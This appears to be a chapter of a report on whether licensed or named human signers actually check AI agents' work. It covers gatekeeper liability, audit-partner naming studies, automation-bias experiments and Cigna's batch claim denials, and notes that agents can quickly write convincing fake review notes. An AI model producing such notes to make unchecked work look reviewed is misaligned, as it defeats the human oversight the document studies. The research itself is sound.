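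Companies may also use AI to sort the exceptions, as one European manufacturer did. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that read reports of deviations and proposed a risk rating for each. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When Bhandari and the client compared the ratings by site, they found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The tool had learned from the data of a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave lower ratings to reports that lacked words such as "sterile". Some of those deviations should have been rated high.

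This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client. But the failure is especially dangerous for a QP, because a QP has less reason to look closely at a deviation that others have rated low. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on. A reviewer who approved ratings one at a time could easily have missed the need for either step.

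Drainage designs also differ from tablets because each one is for a different site. A laboratory can compare every batch of paracetamol with the same specification, but nobody can check whether a design's ponds are big enough without redoing some of the hydrology. Designing 50 flat subdivisions well would be only weak evidence about the agents' work on a steep one. The QP's method therefore seems better suited to agents that do the same narrow task thousands of times, such as matching invoices to orders, than to agents that design something new.

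Even for a narrow task, the vendor's updates are a problem. A tablet manufacturer that buys a new press can evaluate its effect before making the next batch, but a company that rents a model may not be able to evaluate an update before using it. The company could ask for a contract that requires the vendor to keep one version available and give notice of changes, though a small consultancy may not have the bargaining power to get one.

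Drapeau suggests testing the person and the AI system together, and takes the idea from sterile manufacturing. To check a filling line for injectable medicines, operators replace the medicine with a liquid that feeds microbes and run the line. If microbes grow in the vials, the run has failed, whether the fault lay with the room, the equipment or the operators. The equivalent for AI would be to test whether a particular reviewer, working at normal speed, can find known kinds of error in a particular system's output, such as an invented reference or an altered fact.

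The drainage engineer could take such a test on old designs, some of which have the wrong paved area. A pass would be better evidence than the engineer's assurance that they always review carefully. But the result would apply only to that engineer, that version of the agents and that kind of site.

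## Whether a licence at stake makes the signer check

An engineer who could find the wrong paved area in the drainage design may not look for it. Going back to the developer's drawings takes time, and the engineer gains nothing if the design is fine. Professional bodies expect engineers to look anyway, because an engineer could lose their licence over a wrong answer.

Legal scholars have a theory of *gatekeeper liability* for threats of this kind. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term for liability that falls on private parties who can disrupt other people's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An auditor is a gatekeeper because a company without a clean opinion will struggle to sell shares. The drainage engineer is one because the city won't accept a plan without a seal. A misread drawing isn't misconduct, but the engineer, much like the auditor, answers for work that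 someone else did and that the engineer can block.

For the threat to make the engineer check, five things have to be true:

1. The engineer can detect serious errors by checking.
2. Errors that the engineer misses come to light.
3. Someone traces them to the engineer.
4. What the engineer then stands to lose outweighs the cost of checking.
5. The engineer is free to refuse to sign.

These conditions are often not met. The QPs who released contaminated valsartan could not have detected the NDMA with routine tests. An undersized culvert may not flood for decades. If someone has copied a seal from an old drawing, investigators start with the wrong engineer.

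Engineers may not feel free to refuse to sign, because refusing may lose them the client as well as the fee. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists gatekeepers' financial dependence on the clients they are supposed to monitor among the recognised flaws of such liability. Refusing may also fail to stop the project. Kraakman (1998), in the survey *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, says that the success of gatekeeping against deliberate misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. A developer needs only one engineer who will sign, and may well find one who is about to retire and will soon have little need for a licence.

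### A licence as a hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson's word for what the engineer puts at risk is "hostage". *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) analyses how businesses use the equivalent of hostages to make their promises believable. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) works through the case of a manufacturer who could supply a product more cheaply by buying specialised equipment, which would be worthless if the customer cancelled. The manufacturer will offer a lower price to a customer who puts up something valuable and forfeits it on cancelling. If the forfeit is worth as much as the equipment to both sides, the customer cancels only when the product is worth less than it would cost to finish, as a single company owning both businesses would.

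A hostage can screen people before they make a promise, since those who expect to break it are less willing to offer one, and can give them a reason to keep it afterwards. A licence could do both, because it takes years to earn and the engineer can't sell it when trouble approaches. Williamson makes the same point about franchises. The threat to terminate a franchise works only if the owner would suffer a capital loss, so the owner must not be able to sell it to the highest bidder before termination.

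A hostage is also safer to give when the person holding it doesn't want to keep it. Williamson imagines a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. If the hostage is only meant to show good faith, the king should send the daughter the other side finds less attractive, because a holder who likes the hostage may invent a pretext for keeping her. By this reasoning, a licence is safe to pledge. A board can't use or sell a licence it revokes, so it has little reason to invent a violation.

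If the board revokes an engineer's licence after a flood, the residents whose basements flooded get no compensation from it. Damages do compensate them, but also give claimants a reason to exaggerate.

### What a check is worth to the engineer

The conditions can be combined into a rough formula. Let *c* be the cost of checking, *e* the chance that the design contains a serious error, *d* the share of such errors that a check catches, *q* the chance that a missed error comes to light and someone traces it to the engineer, and *L* what the engineer then loses. An engineer who signs without checking expects to lose *e* × *q* × *L*. One who checks expects to lose only *e* × (1 − *d*) × *q* × *L*, but also pays *c*. Checking therefore pays if

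$$c < e \times d \times q \times L$$

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the check takes ten hours at $150 an hour, so *c* is $1,500. Suppose also that 5% of the agents' designs contain a serious error, a check catches 80% of these, half of the missed errors are traced to the engineer, and the engineer then loses $200,000 on average. The check saves the engineer 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $4,000 on average, more than twice its cost.

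It is easy to find circumstances in which it doesn't. Each row below changes one figure.

| What changes | New figure | Value of the check to the engineer | Does a $1,500 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | $4,000 | Yes |
| The agents improve | *e* = 1% | $800 | No |
| Errors take decades to show | *q* = 17% | about $1,300 | No |
| The penalty is mild | *L* = $14,000 | $280 | No |
| Errors are nearly impossible to spot | *d* = 1% | $50 | No |

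The 17% assumes that the undersized culvert floods only in rare storms, which is realistic for drainage. If such a storm has a 2% chance of occurring in any year, the chance of at least one during the engineer's remaining 20 years of practice is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 33%. If half of those floods are traced to the engineer, *q* is 17%. Even this figure overstates the deterrent, because most people worry less about a loss in 15 years than about one next month.

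The $14,000 is roughly what plan stamping cost the Kentucky engineer, counting his 60 hours of ethics training at $150 an hour. A board would presumably be harsher after a flood, and the neighbours might sue. But Kraakman observes that well-capitalised firms invariably protect their managers from liability through insurance or indemnities, so *L* should include only what the engineer can't pass on to an insurer or employer.

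Few engineers would do this arithmetic, and many would check the design out of professional pride even if the risk to their licence didn't justify the effort. The formula estimates only how strong the threat is without that pride.

Refusing to sign may also cost the engineer some amount, *r*. The check then saves the engineer only *qL* − *r* each time it finds an error, so it is worth doing only if *c* < *e* × *d* × (*qL* − *r*). Usually *r* will be small, because the agents can redo the design in two hours. But *r* could be large if the developer has already ordered the pipes and threatens to take all future work elsewhere. With the original figures, the check is no longer worth doing when *r* exceeds $62,500. Above $100,000, an engineer who found an error would lose more by reporting it than by keeping quiet.

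### How a better agent weakens the motive

The fewer mistakes agents make, the less reason the engineer has to check their work. With the invented figures, the engineer no longer gains by checking once fewer than about 1.9% of designs contain a serious error.

The residents may then gain nothing from the improvement. With the original agents, 5% of designs are faulty and the engineer catches 80% of the faults, so 1% of sealed designs contain a serious error. The better agents cut the fault rate to 1%, but the engineer no longer checks, so the figure for sealed designs stays at 1%. The whole benefit goes to the engineer as free time, or to the developer if competition lowers the fee.

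Agents of middling quality could lead to more serious errors in sealed designs than less reliable agents would. If just over 1.9% of the agents' designs have a serious error, the engineer still checks, and only about 0.4% of sealed designs have one. If the agents improve slightly and the engineer stops checking, that share rises to nearly 1.9%.

Checking would still be worthwhile for the residents. If a serious error eventually does $2 million of damage on average, a $1,500 check on the better agents' design prevents 0.01 × 0.8 × $2 million = $16,000 of expected damage. The engineer skips it because they would bear only a small part of that loss.

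The jump is too sharp to be realistic, because engineers can choose how much to check. Suppose one hour spent comparing the paved area and a few other inputs with the drawings catches 40% of the serious errors, and the other nine hours catch another 40%. With the better agents, catching each 40% is worth $400 to the engineer. The first hour costs $150, so it is worth doing, but the other nine cost $1,350 and aren't. With the original agents, those nine hours were worth $2,000, which was more than they cost. So a rational engineer would probably keep the quick check and drop the thorough one as the agents improved.

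The engineer also has to guess how good the agents are. An engineer who has sealed 50 of their designs without a complaint may conclude that the agents rarely make serious mistakes, even though few such mistakes would have caused a flood yet. If the engineer's estimate of *e* falls faster than the true figure, the engineer will stop checking too early.

Punishing engineers for not checking, whether or not the design is wrong, would avoid this problem. If a board audited 2% of sealed designs and an engineer who couldn't show a proper check lost $200,000, skipping the check would cost an average of $4,000 per design, however good the agents were. Boards already punish plan stamping even when the design is sound, but they mostly wait for complaints rather than audit.

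When errors are nearly impossible to spot, no plausible penalty will make the engineer look for them. At a *d* of 1%, a $1,500 check is worthwhile only if the engineer stands to lose at least $6 million. The engineer might still sign the original agents' design unchecked for a fee above $5,000, the expected loss from doing so (0.05 × 0.5 × $200,000). Such a fee is in effect an insurance premium, but it buys poor insurance because the residents can't claim the value of a revoked licence.

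### Audit partners who had to give their names

Audit regulators have changed one of these conditions on a large scale by making audit firms reveal which partner led each audit. Firms and regulators could already identify the partner, so the rules mainly helped investors and other clients trace a bad audit to a person. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, expected this to "create an additional reputation risk" for partners. If partners had been careless because outsiders couldn't identify them, audits should have improved.

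Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. The most common sign is *abnormal accruals*. Profits depend partly on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Abnormal accruals are the part of these estimates that a statistical model can't predict from the company's circumstances. Large ones suggest that managers adjusted the profit and the auditor let them.

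The encouraging evidence comes from the UK, where audit partners have had to sign reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) found that in the first year abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies just met an earnings threshold, auditors issued more qualified reports, and audit fees rose. Compared with a control group, abnormal accruals fell by 0.041, or about 4% of a company's assets, which is a large drop.

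But Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, found no substantial change in audit quality when the Netherlands began requiring audit partners to sign. They compared Dutch audits before and after the rule, and with audits in the UK, which did not yet have such a rule. Their power tests, which estimate how large an effect a study could have missed, suggested that any effect was too small to matter economically.

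As a compromise, the United States has had audit firms name the partner in a separate form on the PCAOB's website, rather than in the audit report, since 31 January 2017. The form is due within 35 days of the report first appearing in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that in the first year, audit quality and fees rose and audits finished sooner.

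Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues (2019) initially found something similar in *What's in a Name?*. Li had also worked on the UK study. The team compared between 2,203 and 3,226 companies with themselves a year earlier and found lower abnormal accruals, a lower predicted risk of misstatement and higher fees, though auditors also seemed more likely to give a wrong opinion on companies' internal controls.

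The researchers then checked whether the same changes had happened at companies the rule did not affect. One control group was large companies that had already named their partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put the recording or transcript online. The other was companies whose auditors had reported in the seven months before the rule took effect. Compared with these groups, eight of nine quality measures showed no statistically significant effect. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner relative to good news. Fees rose about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not significantly relative to the other group.

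A result can be non-significant because the study was too small to detect an effect. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the 95% confidence interval for abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. A modest improvement is therefore possible, but one as large as the British 0.041 is very unlikely.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between the two American studies comes from the control groups. Burke and colleagues compared audits before and after the rule, so anything else that changed in 2017 could have produced their result. The British study had foreign control groups, but *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois, 2024) points out that the 2008 financial crisis and other new requirements in British company law fell in the same period. Both could have affected British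 companies differently from those abroad.

Cunningham and colleagues suggested two other explanations for finding so little. American partners already faced lawsuits and PCAOB inspections, so one more source of pressure may have added nothing. Partners also may not feel that being named on a separate form is the same as signing.

Canada was a good test of both ideas because auditing there is less strictly regulated than in the United States and the country introduced three ways of identifying partners at different times. Auditors in Quebec began putting their permit number in the report in December 2008. Those with clients also listed in the United States later had to file the American form, and a third rule put the partner's name in the report itself for the remaining listed companies. Bédard and colleagues ran four sets of comparisons, including a long-term one for the permit numbers, with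 eight quality measures in each. Only three of the 32 results were significant, all positive. At the usual 5% level, we would expect one or two by chance alone.

So where the name appears probably doesn't matter much. The Dutch result also suggests this, since partners there signed the report in person.

Studies of longer periods haven't settled whether naming the partner improves audits. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) followed American audits for up to three years after the rule. Its abstract reports higher quality and higher costs, but with British companies as a control group, the researchers could not reject the possibility that the rule had no effect. They also criticise a more favourable study, *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, by Dao and colleagues, because it covered companies that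 had named their partners voluntarily before the rule and may have had better audits anyway.

The British finding is now in dispute. *The facade of accountability* (2025) found that both abnormal accruals and "real" earnings management rose after partners began to sign. In real earnings management, managers change the business itself to hit a profit target, for instance by delaying research spending. The paper's interpretation is that companies used the signature as a symbol of rigour, especially in sectors with little risk of lawsuits, where partners worried about keeping clients and fees. Because two studies of the same rule found opposite effects on the same kind of measure, the true effect probably isn't large, and it would be hasty to conclude that signatures make audits worse.

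Names may become more useful as partners build a public record. According to *When and How is Audit Partner Identity Informative?* (2025), financial analysts respond to a partner's quality once the partner has audited listed companies for at least three years.

The employer may matter more than the public. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied American audit firms before the naming rule. When a company had to correct its accounts, the audit firm often replaced the partner, both on that company's audit and at the partner's other clients. But firms with weak quality control kept their low-quality partners, especially those who brought in large fees, even though the firms could trace the errors to them. Naming could help in such cases, because clients could then avoid the partner.

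Audit firms may have become stricter since. *Restoring Trust* (2026), a research summary from NTU in Singapore, reports that partners' careers and job security increasingly depend on audit quality. However, a firm decides how much to spend on quality control, and naming partners could affect that decision. *Audit partner identification and audit quality* (Lee and Levine, 2020) models this interaction. A firm might spend less on catching partners' mistakes if it can rely on clients to punish bad partners.

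None of this research tests what would happen if partners had no licence to lose. Partners were already professionals under supervision, and the rules only made them easier for outsiders to identify. The studies are therefore weak evidence against licensing, but fairly good evidence that naming the signer does little by itself. A company that only adds "approved by" and an employee's name to its agents' work should not assume that the employee will check it more carefully.

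The American data contain a hint that accountability matters more where the stakes are higher. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that abnormal accruals fell at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of litigation. In the formula, weak controls mean a higher *e*, and litigation raises both *q* and *L*. But the pattern didn't hold across their other quality measures, and with so many comparisons a few would look significant by chance.

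### Accountability in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested more directly whether accountable people check what a machine tells them. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants do a simulated flying task with an automated aid. The aid sometimes failed to mention a problem and sometimes recommended the wrong action, but other instruments showed what was happening. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed wrong recommendations less often. Making people accountable for their response time or for keeping the aircraft on target did not have the same effect.

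An engineer whose employer counts sealed designs per week is in effect accountable for speed. The licensing board may also hold the engineer accountable for accuracy, but its oversight is less immediate.

Professional pilots were harder to influence. In an earlier simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no difference. But pilots who said they felt responsible for their performance and for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots may already feel as accountable as an experimenter could make them, which resembles the audit firms' argument about partners. Or careful people may both feel more responsible and check more, in which case threats would not make careless pilots careful.

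Accountability can also make people worse at thinking. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that only some kinds lead to more careful, self-critical thought. Accountability works best when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know the views of the audience they will have to justify themselves to. It also helps if that audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who learn they are accountable only after committing themselves tend to defend what they did.

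A licensing board meets several of these conditions. It is well informed and cares about accuracy, and engineers know about it from the start. But engineers know what the developer wants, and the developer pays the fee. An engineer who reads a finished design may also have partly accepted it before thinking about how to justify it to anyone.

Participants in these experiments knew that someone would question them shortly afterwards, so their *q* was close to 100%, but they risked little more than embarrassment. Engineers, by contrast, face a severe penalty that is distant and unlikely. The experiments therefore give stronger support for promptly asking engineers how they checked a design than for threatening them with revocation years later. None of the experiments put a licence at stake or used an AI agent.

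### Signing at the top of the form

When the PCAOB first proposed in 2009 that audit partners sign their reports, it argued that "the act of signing itself" might make them more careful. A famous study published three years later by Lisa Shu and four colleagues seemed to support this kind of idea. It reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In the study's field experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed first declared about 10% more miles, which would normally mean a higher premium.

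In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they couldn't reproduce the finding, even in a 1,235-person direct repeat of one of the laboratory experiments. The following year, the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper.

Even if the result had been real, it would have been weak evidence about professional seals. The researchers varied when people signed, not whether, and they measured honesty about facts people already knew. An engineer who has not compared the paved area with the drawings could honestly sign at the top of the form and still seal the wrong figure.

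### Work that protects the signer

A threat strong enough to make engineers check might also make them do things that help only themselves. Audit firms warned of this during the American debate over naming audit partners. PricewaterhouseCoopers argued that named partners would be less willing to make the judgements a good audit requires. Cunningham and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which named partners gather more evidence and report more cautiously than is best for everyone. They also cite research linking greater pressure on auditors to extra procedures that don't necessarily find more errors.

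The firms had an interest in avoiding the rule, but some evidence fits their predictions. The British study and several of the American ones found higher fees. *Does audit partner identity disclosure increase audit efforts?* (2026) found that audits of banks in Bangladesh took longer after partners had to give their names. The researchers treat this as a sign of greater effort, but the auditors could have spent the extra days finding errors or preparing a defence in case someone found one later.

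The drainage engineer's simplest defence would be to make everything bigger. Raising every flow by 36% would have covered the agents' mistake about the paved area, and nobody would have noticed it. That might be sensible for one doubtful basin, but doing it on every estate would cost developers a lot of money, and larger pipes can send floodwater faster to the neighbours downstream.

The legal standard also affects what kind of checking the engineer does. The formula assumes that the engineer is punished for any error traced back to them, however carefully they checked. Negligence law usually excuses an engineer who took reasonable care. Kraakman cites an argument that negligence rules give people with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because being careful can remove the whole threat of liability rather than just part of it.

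But an engineer who only appears to have been careful can also escape the whole threat. In the table, a check that catches 1% of errors is worth $50 to the engineer. If a record of having done the check would fully protect them in court, the check is worth the entire $5,000 of expected losses, and the engineer will willingly spend ten hours on it. Tuch mentions, among the flaws of gatekeeper liability, that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing.

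Liability can also discourage checking. Kraakman describes work by Jennifer Arlen on companies that are liable for their employees' misconduct. Monitoring helps such a company prevent misconduct, but it also produces evidence that someone can use against the company, so the company may monitor less. The drainage consultants could face the same choice. If they test their agents on 100 old designs and find five serious errors, they know that they should check every new design, but they have also created a document that a flooded resident's lawyer could use against them.

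An engineer facing these two dangers wants plenty of records that show care and none that show doubts. Producing such records used to take time, which limited how many designs an engineer could pretend to have checked, but agents can now write convincing review notes in a few minutes.

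## Rubber-stamping: signing without checking

An engineer who asks an agent to write fake review notes has chosen not to check the design, but many people who sign unchecked work never make that choice. One may have 39 other designs due by Friday. Another may read all 60 pages carefully and still be unable to tell whether the paved area is correct. These cases need different remedies, even though the city receives the same seal in each.

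| Why nobody checked | The drainage engineer | What would help | What a harsher penalty does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signer will not | Has the time and the skill, but gains too little from checking | A bigger or likelier loss for skipping the check | Gives a reason to check |
| The signer has no time | Has 400 hours of checking to do in a 40-hour week | Fewer designs or more engineers | Adds no hours |
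| The signer cannot | Has never designed for steep ground, or never received the drawing that the agents measured | The right expertise, or better records | Adds no knowledge |

Harsher penalties therefore address only an engineer's weak motive to check. If an engineer is overloaded or doesn't understand the design, a severe enough penalty might make them refuse to sign, which would keep a bad design from being built but wouldn't get it checked.

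A firm could find out which problem it has by changing one thing at a time. It could give the engineer a quiet week and a single design with an incorrect paved area. If the engineer finds the error, the usual problem is lack of time. If the engineer stops after an hour and misses it, the problem is lack of motive. If the engineer works on the design for ten hours and still misses the error, neither threats nor a lighter workload will help much.

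Rubber-stamping often has several causes at once. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed foreclosure papers for GMAC, had about a minute for each document and no personal knowledge of most of what he swore to.

### Forty designs a week

Suppose the consultants' agents produce 40 drainage packages a week, and a full check of each takes ten hours. Checking them all would take 400 hours. One engineer working 40 hours a week could fully check four of them or spend one hour on each package.

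Suppose, using the invented figures from the discussion of incentives, that 5% of designs contain a serious error, a full check catches 80% of these errors, and the first hour alone catches 40%. Two of the week's 40 designs would then contain a serious error on average.

| Who checks what | Designs sealed per week | Of these, designs with a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer checks four fully and seals all 40 | 40 | 1.84 |
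| One engineer spends an hour on each and seals all 40 | 40 | 1.2 |
| One engineer checks four fully and seals only those | 4 | 0.04 |
| Ten engineers check everything fully | 40 | 0.4 |

If one engineer is going to seal all 40 designs each week, spending an hour on each is better than fully checking only four, because the first hour of checking is the most productive. But an hour gives the engineer little chance to direct or supervise the work, and by signing the form they still certify that they did. An engineer who seals only the four designs they fully checked is being honest, but leaves 36 unsealed every week. After a 50-week year, 1,800 designs would be waiting, and the developers would probably complain.

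Agents save most of the labour even when engineers check every page. At 80 hours per project, 40 drainage designs a week used to take 80 engineers. With agents and full checks they take ten, a saving of seven-eighths. The firm has to rubber-stamp only if it wants to pay one engineer instead of ten.

Heavy reviewing loads are normal in some professions. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. In an eight-hour day with no other duties, they would have less than five minutes per report.

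### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and its partner The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, an insurer that covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, had arranged for these reviews to take almost no time, far less than five minutes.

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company drew up a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness. Software flags claims that don't match the list. A medical director, who is a licensed doctor, then signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

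Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which takes about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending ten minutes on each of those claims would have taken more than 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

All three causes of rubber-stamping seem to have been present. The directors had little to fear from a wrong denial, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. They received monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information about the patient, so a director who spent longer on one would still have had little information to judge it by. Even if a state had threatened their licences, the directors couldn't have reviewed 121,000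 claims, so they could only have stopped signing.

Cigna's own figures suggest why it didn't hire more doctors. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Former executives said that a denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process in the usual way, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor. The denials were profitable only because no doctor spent any time on them, since proper reviews would have cost more than they saved.

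Most of the denials may still have been right. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and a sensible list applied mechanically might be right nearly every time. But at least one denial was wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

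Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen only after treatment, so they never deny anyone care. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a statement in which Cigna added that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

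Cigna has a point when it says its system isn't AI, since matching claims against a fixed list is very different from what a language model does. It is harder to accept that the system isn't an algorithm in the usual sense of the word. Neither label matters much in judging the signature, because a director who signs 50 denials in ten seconds hasn't checked them, whatever produced them. A fixed list is, if anything, easier to check than an agent's reasoning.

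Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss at the end of March 2025 and denied the rest. Drozd found that the plaintiffs had not yet made out a claim for denied benefits, and that three of them lacked standing because Cigna had offered evidence that their claims never went through PxDx. But he let other plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. Under the plan, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna thought its process met this requirement because doctors control PxDx, but Drozd rejected a reading under which an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

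This ruling addressed whether the patients' allegations would amount to a breach if true, but did not settle whether they are true. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed in August 2026, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and a similar class action is under way in Connecticut. The two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and Cigna until January 2027 to file its opposition. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

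Some states already require clinicians to judge each case themselves. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician, or another professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the patient's own history. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

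Neither law sets a minimum review time, so a doctor who opens each file for 20 seconds might claim to have complied. The laws may work better by making small denials unprofitable. If every denial needs a real review, denying a claim to save $135 costs an insurer more than it saves, and the insurer will probably go back to paying such claims without reading them, as Cigna once did for the nerve test.

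### What reviewers miss when they do look

Cigna's directors didn't look at the files, but people who do look can still let errors through, because automation bias leads them to trust the machine's output too readily. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where the person follows the machine's wrong advice. The drainage engineer could make the first kind by not noticing a missing overflow channel, or the second by accepting the 30%.

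The closest experiment to signing off a finished draft involved 20 primary care doctors. Each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients, and researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the doctors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) puts the range at 13 to 15, so only a quarter to a third of the doctors dealt adequately with any given error. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. They may have been less careful than usual because the patients weren't real.

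Training people in the weaknesses of AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Because only half of their cases contained errors in the advice, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, though, so the course may have helped somewhat.

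Experience may help protect people from accepting an AI's mistakes. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, showed nine radiologists brain scans on which AI had marked possible aneurysms, some of them false alarms. Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain there was nothing at the false-alarm sites in 63% of their ratings. With the AI's marks, the figure fell to 23%. The three most experienced readers stayed at 63%, but three readers are too few to settle the matter. In an older study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%.

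Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because ignoring it could have legal consequences. This suggests that liability may not make signers more independent. A radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI is harder to defend in court than one who agreed with it. An engineer could reason the same way about replacing the agents' figure with their own.

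Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but about 7% of the time they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, apparently because hurried experts relied more on the AI. An engineer with one hour instead of ten might therefore accept about as many wrong figures, but with larger errors.

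In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong unrealistically often. The researchers planted errors in four of 18 drafts or three of six cases. If the drainage agents make a serious mistake in one design out of a hundred, an engineer could go months without seeing one, and would probably be less alert than the doctors were. The published catch rates may therefore be too high for agents that rarely make serious mistakes.

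Less attention isn't always a mistake. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in one national breast-screening programme spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans it had left unclassified. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans, the cancer detection rate with AI would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group without it. If a machine is that good at part of a job, a quick signature on that part does little harm but also adds little.

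Other results are also reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. But that percentage includes observations where the AI was right and so couldn't have misled anyone. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared doctors' notes with and without the chatbot and found no sign that doctors were copying its assessments.

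There is less evidence outside medicine. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people who test AI systems for flaws often accepted an agent's verdicts and draft reports with little change. There seem to be no experiments on accountants, although *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) concludes that agents' audit papers are not yet fit to use without professional review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a programming study of 28 people in which disclosing that AI had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved some aspects of performance. So a signer should presumably know which pages an agent wrote.

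### Too little evidence, or too convincing

A diligent doctor could have found the errors in those drafts. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) has the best evidence on what happens when errors are very hard to find. The researchers produced a scientific paper describing an AI agent's work and planted errors that misrepresented what the agent had done. Eight people had an hour each to find them. The four who received the paper and the agent's code reported 21 problems in total, only one of which matched a planted error. The other four also received the agent's working records and an "audit agent" that could search them and answer questions, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors each.

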